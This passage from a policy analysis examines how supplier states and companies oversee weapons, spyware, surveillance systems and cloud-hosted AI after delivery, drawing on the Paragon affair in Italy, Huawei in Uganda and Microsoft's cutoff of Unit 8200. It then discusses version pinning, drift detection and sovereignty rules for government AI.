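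In August, DSCA reworded the whole chapter to close several audit recommendations. DSCA's covering memo, *Chapter 8 End Use Monitoring Administrative and Clarification Updates* (2026), describes the changes as clarifications that do not change policy. Discovering misuse therefore still depends largely on what embassy staff happen to notice or what someone reports to them.

An advanced AI model could qualify for enhanced monitoring under the first criterion, because anyone who stole its weights would gain the technology. The United States would then have a reason to guard the model closely, but that reason would be unrelated to whether the recipient could control it.

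### Do export controls reach AI models?

A supplier state usually needs legal control over the export of an AI system before it can attach conditions to the system. Kolja Brockmann explains how uncertain that control is in a 2026 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Export-control lists describe military goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Many states base their lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls. The lists can cover an AI model, or the algorithm and data behind it, as "software" or "technology".

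Software needs a licence if a list names it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use another item on the list. Technology, meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a product, needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that put it on the list. States interpret both tests differently, some more strictly than others.

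A basic learning algorithm usually fails the "required" test because it has so many uses. Training data can come closer to passing, since the choice of data and labels often reveals what the model is for. If a company labels thousands of thermal images of tanks to train the guidance system of a listed missile, a licensing officer could make a good case that the missile requires that data set. Brockmann notes that many arms makers commission their own data in this way, which makes classification easier.

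The tests work badly for a general-purpose model that an army buys off the shelf and then uses to help choose targets, because nobody designed the model specially for a weapon. If its developer has published the weights, the model may also count as material "in the public domain", which is generally exempt. Brockmann warns that controls could not cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

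*Catch-all* controls can cover unlisted items when they are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Most armies are not under an embargo, and the hypothetical police force is not an army, so its face-recognition software might not need a licence under these international standards. Individual states can set stricter rules, and arms-exporting states also have duties under the Arms Trade Treaty and the Geneva Conventions.

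Even when a model clearly needs a licence, customs officers cannot see it leave, because the developer sends it over a network. Authorities have to audit exporters and examine their computers, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Hosted deployment is even harder to monitor, because the recipient gets answers but the model does not move, so it is less obvious that the supplier has exported anything.

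Brockmann proposes that states explain how they interpret the two tests, consider adding AI technologies such as face recognition to the lists, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users. These changes would give supplier states more chances to refuse a sale or attach conditions, but they would not help a recipient find out why its system keeps flagging the wrong people.

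### Serial numbers, seals and logs

Inspectors can use serial numbers to check that an army still has the missiles it was supplied, because a missile can be in only one place. If the army gives a missile away, the next inventory will show that it is missing. An inventory would not reveal that the army had given away a copy of an AI model's weights, because the army would still have the original.

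Seals have a closer equivalent in software. An inspector can calculate a file's *cryptographic hash* and compare it with the one the supplier recorded at delivery. The hash is a short string that in practice changes if anyone alters any part of the file. But a recipient that retrained its model to remove a bias would also change the hash, so an inspector who treated every change as tampering would punish the recipient for exercising oversight. In a managed on-site deployment, the supplier changes the file with every update, so the inspector would need a new hash from the supplier each time and would have to trust the supplier's claim that the update was harmless.

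When the supplier hosts the AI, inspectors have nothing to count at the recipient's site. An unauthorised transfer might be one ministry lending its password to another, which the supplier would be more likely to spot in its own records than an inspector would by visiting the building.

Those records could also show how a model is used, which Golden Sentry cannot do for weapons. Suppose a ministry licenses a model to sort benefit claims and then asks it to identify the organisers of a protest. A full log would contain the request, and a supplier state could make access to such logs a condition of the export. This is plausible, since a spyware vendor has already tried to inspect its customers' logs.

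The recipient would have good reasons to refuse. A foreign government that sees a missile inventory learns how many missiles an army has, but one that sees the log of a military AI system could learn whom the army is looking for, where it is looking and what it does not know. Even a law-abiding defence ministry would want to keep that from an ally. The supplier could pass on only totals, such as the number of requests of each type, but someone would have to classify the requests, and the supplier state would have to trust the classification.

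If the agreement is vague, the supplier also cannot tell from logs whether a use is forbidden. In one of GAO's cases, officials suspected that a recipient was using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided there had been no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly limited the aircraft's use. Writing such limits for a general-purpose model would be harder, since buyers want it partly for tasks they have not thought of yet.

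### The honest recipient

American monitoring is designed for recipients that might sell a weapon, lose it or use it against the wrong people. Those are sensible worries about a Stinger missile, but they do not fit the invented police force. The force used its software to look for wanted people, as the contract allowed. It gave nobody else access, kept its passwords safe and would have let inspectors in. It could have kept all four American undertakings and still arrested the wrong man, because it could not find or fix the fault.

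The undertakings also require the recipient to give information and access to the supplier state, but they do not entitle the recipient to the supplier's test results or to a warning before an update. That matters less for a missile than for an AI system, because a missile rarely changes after delivery.

Monitoring can use up some of the capacity that a weak recipient needs for its own oversight. Its staff have to keep the records, guard the stores and escort the inspectors. The recipient also pays for any controls, such as frequent testing, that the United States demands beyond the usual enhanced checks. According to DSCA's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program*, the requirements apply equally to all recipients, including small ministries. A ministry with three competent engineers might have to assign one of them to showing a foreign government that it is complying. Embassy staff told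 GAO that some recipients are less able than others to report their own problems, and those are presumably the ones least able to oversee an AI system.

Parts of the American system would still be worth copying. Before a government-to-government sale, embassy officials must assess whether the recipient can use the weapon as intended and protect its technology. For AI, they could also assess whether the recipient can test the system, correct it and stop it safely. Certifying storage sites offers a model for enforcing this requirement, because the United States delays delivery until the site is good enough or the recipient has made up for the site's weaknesses. A supplier state could likewise withhold an AI system until the recipient had the access and staff to test it, or had arranged for a trusted laboratory to do so.

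The weakest states would wait longest under such a rule, and some would buy from a country with looser requirements. Officials judging whether a friendly ministry could handle an AI system would also have a reason to be lenient, as the embassy staff who monitor American weapons do now. Those staff also manage the transfers and have to stay on good terms with the recipient's armed forces. A Pentagon official told GAO that they might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of upsetting the relationship.

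## What happens when surveillance suppliers try to police their customers?

American officials can count an ally's missiles but seldom learn how its soldiers use them, whereas some companies that sell spyware to governments promise to check how their customers use it. Spyware infects a phone and copies its messages, usually without the owner noticing. It need not involve AI, but its buyers depend on the supplier much as buyers of AI do, because the supplier must keep finding new ways into phones as Apple and Google close the old ones. Some products also log each operation, so anyone who could read the log might learn whether a government had spied on a journalist. In 2025 the Israeli company Paragon Solutions offered to run such a check in Italy, but the Italian intelligence services refused.

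### Paragon's offer

Paragon sold its spyware, Graphite, to Italy's foreign intelligence agency, AISE, and its domestic one, AISI. The fullest account of how they used it is *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), by COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees both agencies. According to the report, AISE signed a contract in December 2023 that barred it from using Graphite on journalists, human rights activists, and targets from certain countries. AISI's terms were similar.

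To infect a phone, the attacker added its owner to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file. The phone automatically created a preview of the file, which was enough to install the spyware. WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, fixed the flaw in December, and on 31 January 2025 warned the users it believed had been attacked. Seven of them had Italian numbers. Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who work for a charity that rescues migrants at sea, came forward, as did Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage. Cancellato was known for a report on links between young fascists and the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni.

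The committee concluded in June 2025 that the agencies had lawfully spied on Casarini and Caccia with Graphite, and had not spied on Cancellato. It also heard that the contract allowed the targeting of the two charity workers, because the agencies had pursued them over possible links to irregular immigration and not as human rights activists. On that reading, the customer decides who counts as an activist, so a log of whose phones the agency entered would not settle whether it had broken the contract.

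Four days after the committee published its findings, Paragon announced that it had offered the government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. It said it had ended its Italian contracts because the authorities turned the offer down. The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit* notes that no spyware company had publicly admitted to dropping a government over abuse before.

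Intelligence sources said in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* that they refused the proposed check because it was "invasive, unverifiable in its scope, results and method". They argued that letting a private foreign company carry it out would have exposed confidential data and damaged the agencies' standing with other countries' services.

### Who could check the log?

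Graphite keeps two sets of records, both on the customer's servers. A database holds what the agency took from each phone. An audit register lists every operation and every login, including those by Paragon's engineers for maintenance. According to COPASIR, the agencies can delete material from the database but not entries from the register. Paragon told the committee that it could not see whom its customers targeted.

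Elsewhere, the same document says the agencies cannot erase the databases without the supplier's help, and asks parliament to deal with the problem because Italian law requires them to destroy intercepted material. The two passages are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, two well-funded intelligence agencies had bought a system that left them unable to carry out a basic legal duty without a foreign company's help.

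On 7 May 2025, members of the committee visited both agencies, typed Cancellato's number into the database and the register, and found nothing. The committee later explained that it had known of Paragon's offer and had preferred to search the records itself, judging the two methods equivalent, as Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* recounts. (Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, examines phones for spyware.)

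The two methods were not quite equivalent. The committee's search was better evidence than the agencies' word, but its members saw only what the system displayed for one phone number, on servers that the agencies controlled. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) points out that a log may be alterable even without a delete button, and that the agencies had had months since the first press reports to make any changes. It argues that only an independent forensic examination could establish that the records were intact. Nobody has shown that the agencies changed anything.

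Paragon wrote the software, so it was probably better able than a group of politicians to recognise tampering. But it had a commercial interest in the outcome, and its founders include a former Israeli prime minister and a former head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit. An intelligence agency would be reckless to show such a company its list of targets, and an ally that had shared secrets with Italy might well have objected.

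The Italian agencies were unwilling to undergo Paragon's audit on grounds of secrecy, but they also complained that it was "unverifiable". This implies that their own engineers could not have overseen the audit or confirmed what Paragon was reading and whether its result was correct. Secrecy is a strong reason to refuse an audit by Paragon, but it would be a much weaker reason to refuse one by an Italian forensic examiner with security clearance. COPASIR describes only its own searches and inspections of authorisation papers, not a forensic examination of that kind.

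### Who ended the contract?

In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Paragon had halted its contract with Italy, but a minister said the intelligence services' contract continued, according to SecurityWeek. On 14 February the agencies and Paragon agreed not to use Graphite on new targets while the committee investigated. Intelligence sources quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore said the relationship ended on 12 April, when both sides signed a document terminating it with no further obligations. Paragon says it decided to end the contract. The committee wrote only that "the decision" to rescind the contract was made after the suspension, without saying who made it. Osservatorio Nessuno took this to mean the agencies.

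Italy's intelligence committee voted unanimously to reserve the right to declassify the transcript of Paragon's testimony, according to Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing*. In *Il caso Paragon solutions* (2025), the constitutional lawyer V. Pupo calls the government's handling of the affair opaque and often contradictory.

The dispute matters because cutting off a customer is the main penalty a supplier has. If Paragon ended the contract because the agencies refused the check, it gave up revenue to enforce its terms. If both sides agreed to part in April, the agencies lost little by refusing, because by then they had stopped using the product on new targets and Paragon had almost nothing left to withhold.

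### What investigators found later

A week after the committee's findings came out, Citizen Lab reported finding traces of Graphite attacks on the iPhones of two more journalists. One was Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage's Naples newsroom, and the other asked to remain anonymous. The same attacker's iMessage account appeared on both phones. Spyware companies normally give each customer separate infrastructure, so the researchers concluded that a single customer had targeted both journalists. They had not yet found traces on Cancellato's Android phone, but warned that such phones often overwrite the relevant records.

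In March 2026, prosecutors in Rome and Naples confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone with Graphite. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of 'ethical spyware'* calls this the first official confirmation. Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) reports that John Scott-Railton, a Citizen Lab researcher, asked why earlier official inquiries had not confirmed the hack.

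The confirmation does not show that the committee was wrong about the Italian agencies. Paragon has customers in many countries, and its contracts did not forbid targeting Italian numbers. A foreign government could have hacked Cancellato, in which case the Italian agencies' logs would be genuine but contain no record of the attack. Checking one customer's log can clear that customer, but to identify the culprit, investigators would need the other customers' logs, or Paragon's help in working out which customer used which servers and accounts.

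Italian prosecutors were still waiting in June 2026 for Israel to answer their formal requests, and Paragon was not cooperating despite its repeated public offers to clarify alleged abuses (Violante, 2026, *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*). The Israeli human rights lawyer Itay Mack believes that Israel could compel its companies to answer such requests but has never done so, according to TechCrunch's *Paragon is not collaborating with Italian authorities probing spyware attacks, report says*. In 2026, Spain's High Court closed an inquiry into spying on Spanish politicians, citing the same lack of cooperation from Israel. A supplier's offer to audit therefore gives less assurance than it seems to if the supplier can choose when to make it and its own government will not enforce it.

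The parliamentary committee kept asking about other journalists and some well-known figures in Italian finance. According to Dagospia's *Chi ha spiato giornalisti, attivisti e manager utilizzando il software 'graphite'* (2026), the government's own security authority supplied information and confirmed that the agencies had acted within the law.

### Vetting, disconnection and discovery

Paragon's rivals make similar promises. In its first *Transparency and Responsibility Report*, published in 2021, NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, said it reviewed a government's human rights record before a sale, limited use by contract to fighting serious crime and terrorism, and required customers to cooperate when it investigated a complaint. It also said it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after finding misuse. NSO did not name them, so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose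 them because their misuse was the worst or because they were the least profitable.

NSO says it does not see whom its customers target, so it generally needs an allegation from someone else before it can investigate. The first Pegasus scandal in Europe broke in 2021, when journalists coordinated by Forbidden Stories revealed that dozens of European activists, politicians and reporters had been targets.

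Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells equipment that extracts data from phones in police possession. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported in *A Digital Prison* that Serbian authorities had used it to unlock the phones of a journalist and of activists, and had then installed spyware on some of them. About ten weeks later Cellebrite announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products. Three days after that, Amnesty published evidence that the authorities had used Cellebrite's tools on a student protester's phone on 25 December, after the first report came out. Cellebrite could evidently cut off a customer, but it did so only after researchers had uncovered how its equipment was being used.

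Outsiders also exposed the Italian cases. WhatsApp and Apple warned the targets, and Citizen Lab examined their phones. Microsoft likewise withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 after newspapers reported what the unit was doing with them. Suppliers may catch more misuse than the public knows about, because a company that catches a customer has good reason to keep the matter private. But the companies have published too little for anyone to tell how often this happens.

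COPASIR complained that messaging companies' warnings can reveal lawful intelligence operations. It asked parliament to consider having an official body verify whether surveillance is legitimate before the company tells the user. The worry is reasonable, since a warning to a real terrorist could ruin an investigation. But if such a body had handled Cancellato's case and been slow or deferential, he might never have learned of the attack, and Paragon and COPASIR would have had nothing to check.

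Some recipients have the capacity for oversight but do not want to be overseen. Poland's anti-corruption bureau had Krzysztof Brejza's phone infected with Pegasus while he was running the campaign against the governing party. He told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that his attackers took 85,000 messages and that national television broadcast doctored versions. In Spain and Hungary, authorities have cited national security to deny targets even basic information. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware, recalls that national governments refused to cooperate with it. In 2023 the parliament called for governments to notify people they had spied on and for an independent laboratory to examine phones. By November 2026 neither the European Commission nor the member states had followed up, according to Saskia Bricmont, another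 member of the inquiry.

Better manuals or more engineers would not have protected Brejza, because the bureau was getting what it wanted from the product. They might have protected people from the hypothetical police force's biased face-recognition system, because that force wanted to fix the system's error but could not.

### Suppliers inside the control room

Both failures occur together in city surveillance systems, which link street cameras, number-plate readers and often face recognition to a police control centre. Many African governments have bought these systems from abroad. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network published a study of such purchases in eleven countries. It put the spending at more than $2 billion, an average of over $180 million per country.

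Governments financed some of these purchases with *tied loans*, which the borrower must spend on companies from the lender's country. A tied loan may leave a ministry with only one or two suppliers to choose from, which weakens its position before the system arrives. In an open competition, it could reject a supplier that refused to let it test the software. The ministry must also keep repaying the loan even if the system disappoints. Spending totals don't show who can change a watchlist or a threshold once the cameras are running. Better evidence for that comes from inside particular control centres.

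Data-protection law often protects residents less than its name suggests. Uganda's 2019 Data Protection and Privacy Act allows authorities to process personal data without consent for national security or to investigate crime, which are the purposes police use the cameras for.

The best-known allegations about suppliers' staff concern Huawei, the Chinese company that built surveillance systems for several African governments. In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* published *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents*, by Joe Parkinson, Nicholas Bariyo and Josh Chin. Security officials told the reporters that Ugandan police had spent days trying to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician, before asking Huawei technicians stationed at police headquarters for help. The technicians got into Wine's WhatsApp group within two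 days. Police then broke up the rallies he was planning and arrested him and dozens of supporters. According to the same article, Huawei employees in Zambia helped the authorities get into opposition bloggers' phones and Facebook pages and locate the bloggers for arrest.

Huawei and both governments rejected the allegations. The reporters found no evidence that the company's executives in China knew of or approved the work. Much of the account relies on unnamed officials, and no outside investigator has examined the systems involved. The account is credible enough to take seriously, but it does not show how common such help is.

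If the account is right, the Ugandan police lacked the skill to do what they wanted, which gave Wine some protection until the supplier's technicians helped them. The technicians were also the people best placed to notice and report misuse. A supplier's on-site staff can make up for a recipient's lack of engineers, but their presence makes the supplier a poor auditor, because they may be taking part in the operations they would have to investigate.

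### Buyers with purposes of their own

African governments have their own reasons for buying surveillance technology from China. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), urges policymakers to look at why governments want this technology, including their worries about crime. Iginio Gagliardone, in *China, Africa, and the Future of the Internet* (2019), argues that China has not simply exported its own model of the internet to African governments, which have used Chinese support to pursue their own plans. The same cameras can help a mayor who wants fewer robberies and a president who wants to know where the opposition is meeting.

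A ruler who chooses a system for spying on opponents is responsible for that choice, whatever the supplier's sales staff promised. But choosing a system freely does not give the buyer the ability to run it. A government can know what it wants from its cameras and still depend on foreign technicians to repair them, update the face-recognition model and explain why it flagged the wrong person.

It can be hard to tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to oversee its surveillance systems. Officials who fear scrutiny can blame a staff shortage, and those embarrassed by a real shortage may cite national security instead. One way to find out is to offer help, such as a free, independent test of a police force's error rates. A force that only lacks engineers has good reason to accept, provided the testers keep its watchlist secret. If it turns down every tester, including those from its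 own country, unwillingness is the more likely explanation.

The distinction also affects what help is safe to give. Training, source code and full access to the system would let the hypothetical police force correct its biased matches. Going by the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, the same help would have let the Ugandan police read Wine's messages without asking Huawei.

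## Who controls government AI hosted in a foreign company's cloud?

Paragon's spyware kept its records on the customers' own servers. When a government uses AI in a foreign company's cloud, its requests and the AI's answers pass through the company's machines, so the company could in principle see far more than Paragon said Paragon could. How much the company looks at depends on its policies and on what the government has negotiated. The company can also cut off the government's access.

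### One request, from the ministry to the model and back

An official in a hypothetical welfare ministry pastes a disability claim into a form and asks an AI model for a summary. The ministry rents the model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Other hosts handle requests in similar stages, though the details differ.

| Stage | Who can see the request | Who can change what happens | Who can refuse |
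|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Host sees which account is asking | Ministry decides which staff have accounts; host runs the login system | Either |
| Data centre | Host's machines | Ministry picks an area from the host's menu; host routes the request within it | Host |
| Model | Host's machines, in readable form | Host and developer choose the weights; ministry writes instructions and can sometimes fine-tune | Model may decline the task |
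| Safety filters | Host's software | Ministry can adjust some thresholds; host sets the limits | Host's software |
| Logs and abuse checks | Host's software and sometimes its staff | Host; ministry can apply to switch off human review | Host can slow or suspend the account |
| Answer | Ministry | Ministry can edit or ignore it | Ministry |

The type of deployment the ministry chooses determines where its requests may be processed. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, a standard deployment processes requests within the geography the customer names. A "data zone" deployment may process them anywhere in the zone, such as the European Union, and a "global" one anywhere that Microsoft runs the model. All three keep stored data in the chosen geography. New models usually reach global deployments first and single regions last, so a ministry that insists on local processing often has to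 wait for them.

The filters check both the prompt and the answer in real time. A claim that describes a suicide attempt could trigger a filter, and the official would get a refusal instead of a summary. Separate software looks for patterns suggesting that a customer is breaking Microsoft's code of conduct. When it finds one, it may select a sample of prompts and answers. Another AI model reviews the sample by default, and Microsoft employees sometimes read it. Employees need a manager's approval to do so, and those who read samples from deployments in the European Economic Area work there.

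Customers approved by Microsoft can have the human review and its storage switched off. Automated checks may continue, though Microsoft warns that they may be less accurate without people. If they suggest severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to turn human review back on. The ministry can check whether storage is off by looking for a setting called "ContentLogging" in its account, but it relies on Microsoft to report that setting accurately.

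A ministry may also misjudge which company is handling its data. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and says OpenAI cannot see the prompts. But according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Anthropic runs the Claude models offered on the same menu and processes their prompts, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. An official who switches models to get better summaries could therefore send disability claims to a different company.

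### How the model changes under the same name

Hosts change models to make them safer or cheaper to run, often without telling customers. If a customer requests a model by a general name, the host can switch that name to a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 through such a name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

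Customers usually protect themselves through *version pinning*, which means asking for one particular version and keeping it until the host retires it. Microsoft promises in its retirement policy to keep the weights of models in general release fixed, normally for 18 months from launch, and to give at least 60 days' notice of retirement. When a model is retired, standard deployments upgrade automatically, or stop working if the customer has opted out of upgrades. Microsoft grants no extensions and can give shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. Pinning therefore gives the ministry time to test a replacement but no right to keep the old model.

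Even that time can be hard to use. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved standard deployments in eight regions to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered as a standard deployment. A ministry that kept its processing in one region could have tried the new model beforehand only through a deployment covering a wider area, and its own rules might have forbidden it to send real claims there. Microsoft sensibly advises customers with high-risk uses to upgrade manually and certify each new version, but a ministry needs testers to do this.

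A model pinned to one version can still behave differently, because the weights are only part of the system. The host may move the model to other chips, compress it to save money, or change the hidden instructions that precede each request. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared a hosted model's behaviour in June and August, using the most specific model name the provider offered. The model used its extended reasoning in 59 per cent of runs in June and in all of them in August 2026. One measure of bias halved, while a related one did not change.

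Outsiders can detect many such changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token, or word fragment. Some hosts also report the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers averaged them over several requests and compared the averages from two dates. They then repeatedly shuffled the results between the two dates to see how often chance alone would produce as large a gap.

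Researchers monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices OpenAI charges for GPT-4.1. The method works only where the host reports the model's output probabilities, which was true of 23 per cent of the reachable models on one large marketplace. It also cannot tell whether the model or the chip it runs on has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output, and reports tests on 131 hosted models.

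These tests work best against a host that is careless or that changes the model without saying so. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest host might recognise the test queries and send only those to the right model. Whenever a test indicates a change, the ministry still has to repeat its acceptance test.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets published a joint investigation into what followed, based on leaked documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Microsoft's engineers helped build a separate area of Azure where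 the unit stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects.

By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents do not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza, and several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

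Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. It had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring, interviewing dozens of employees, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In the same statement, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see Israeli government systems in other companies' clouds. The Israeli army denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing data.

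On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. Six weeks later Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, documents and messages, without opening any of the customer's files. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

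Microsoft cut off a use that it had not inspected. It could see from its own records that the customer was using a lot of storage, but the evidence of what the storage was for came from journalists. The barrier Smith described was a promise to customers, and Microsoft's promises vary by product. By default, its staff may read flagged prompts to AI models. The host may therefore read some of a ministry's requests, but citizens can't rely on it to notice if the ministry abuses them.

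Unit 8200 coped fairly well when Microsoft cut off its access. It appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said the data was bound for Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Israeli officials told reporters that the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability.

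That may have been too optimistic. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six recordings of his calls. According to a court filing, Israeli authorities have been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the service that stored them. The defence wants the court to stop authentication of the copies, and no ruling has been reported.

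Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged. The company said it had given the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. It promised to review national-security contracts more closely before signing them and to give employees a new channel for raising concerns, but it did not promise to inspect customers' content. Microsoft will therefore still rely largely on employees, journalists and its own billing records to learn of abuse.

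### What the usual remedies leave out

If the data centre is inside the recipient's borders, the building and its local staff are under the recipient's law, but the host is still bound by the law of its own country. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession, custody or control if served with a valid legal order, even if the data are stored abroad. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. The Act can also apply to a European company that does enough business in the United States.

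Investigators still need a warrant or other legal process, so the Act does not let American officials browse a foreign ministry's files. It also gives providers a specific way to challenge orders that conflict with a foreign country's law, but only if that country has made an agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia have. Poor countries are less likely to have one. Because the Act covers data that a provider holds, a ministry can reduce its exposure by having the host store as little as possible.

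Location can create legal risks as well as remove them. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that foreign courts might order cloud companies to surrender data or restrict services over human rights violations. The centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes a complaint the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since filed in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters.

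Customer-held encryption keys protect stored data. If the ministry keeps the only key outside the host's systems, the data is unreadable on a stolen disk or in a copy that the host hands to a court. But an ordinary model cannot summarise an encrypted claim. The host's machine has to decrypt it first, and whoever controls the machine could then read it. The host could also close the account, leaving the ministry unable to reach its files even though it holds the key.

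*Confidential computing* is meant to protect data during processing. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that the host's administrators cannot read. Before sending any data, the ministry requests a signed hash of the software loaded in that area from the chip. It checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and the hash against the one it expects, and sends the data only if both checks pass. If the hash also covers the model's weights, the ministry would notice immediately if someone secretly replaced the model.

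The ministry must still trust the chip maker, which is usually American, and someone must have examined the software to know that the expected hash belongs to a safe version. Researchers have also repeatedly defeated such protections by tampering with the hardware, and the host has physical access to it. The host can also switch the machine off, regardless of the encryption. If the host cannot see the requests, it cannot check them for abuse unless the protected software includes a filter for this.

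Some American companies now offer "sovereign" clouds, with local staff and separate operations. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in one for Europe, according to a company statement cited in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). Local administrators can refuse an improper request from headquarters, and local courts can hold them accountable if they comply. But the parent company still owns the business and usually writes the software, so local staff may be able to delay an update they distrust but not write a replacement.

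A disconnected installation limits the supplier's control the most. The system runs on the ministry's premises with no link to the supplier, so the supplier cannot read requests or switch the system off remotely. This requires removing every connection. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) lists remote logins, software updates, custody of keys and even payment systems among the foreign dependencies that can remain after the hardware has moved. Full disconnection also ends the supplier's monitoring, as Microsoft's remark about customers' own servers implies, and means the ministry must install every security patch by hand.

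### The European Union's proposed levels

The European Commission has tried to turn these distinctions into purchasing rules. On 3 June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve before it becomes law. The Commission is worried about dependence on foreign providers. European companies held only about 29 per cent of their home cloud market in 2017, and their share has fallen since, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

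Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the proposal's four levels of assurance for public buyers. Level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU, and level 2 requires the provider to demonstrate independence from third countries. Level 3 adds criteria for European ownership, control and personnel. Level 4 requires full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, member states would assess the risks of their own public services. Going by Großwald's summary, an American company's local subsidiary could easily reach level 1 but would struggle to reach level 3.

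Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* that the draft would also have public bodies use and promote open-source components, taking account of security, function and cost. That could help with oversight, since a ministry can inspect open code or pay someone else to do so. The four levels, though, mainly concern who could interfere with a service. A wholly European host could meet all of them and still replace the model at 60 days' notice, and the ministry would still need the same testers.

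European governments can make such demands because together they buy a great deal. They still find it hard to switch suppliers. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) quotes observers saying that European customers rarely manage to move a service even from one American supplier to another. A small state could copy the EU's criteria into its own tenders, but perhaps no bidder would meet them.

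### Is a weak recipient safer with a host?

Hosting has advantages for a ministry with three engineers. The host employs people to watch for intruders at night, and it can fix a flaw in its software for every customer at once. If the ministry ran its own servers, it would probably patch them late and might never notice that someone had stolen an official's password.

A single flaw in a large cloud can expose all its customers. In July 2026 the security company Wiz announced that it had found a flaw that could have compromised Microsoft and thousands of its cloud customers, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026). Small ministries would not necessarily be safer running their own systems, since flaws there attract less attention and may go unrepaired for years. The case for cloud hosting is still stronger on security.

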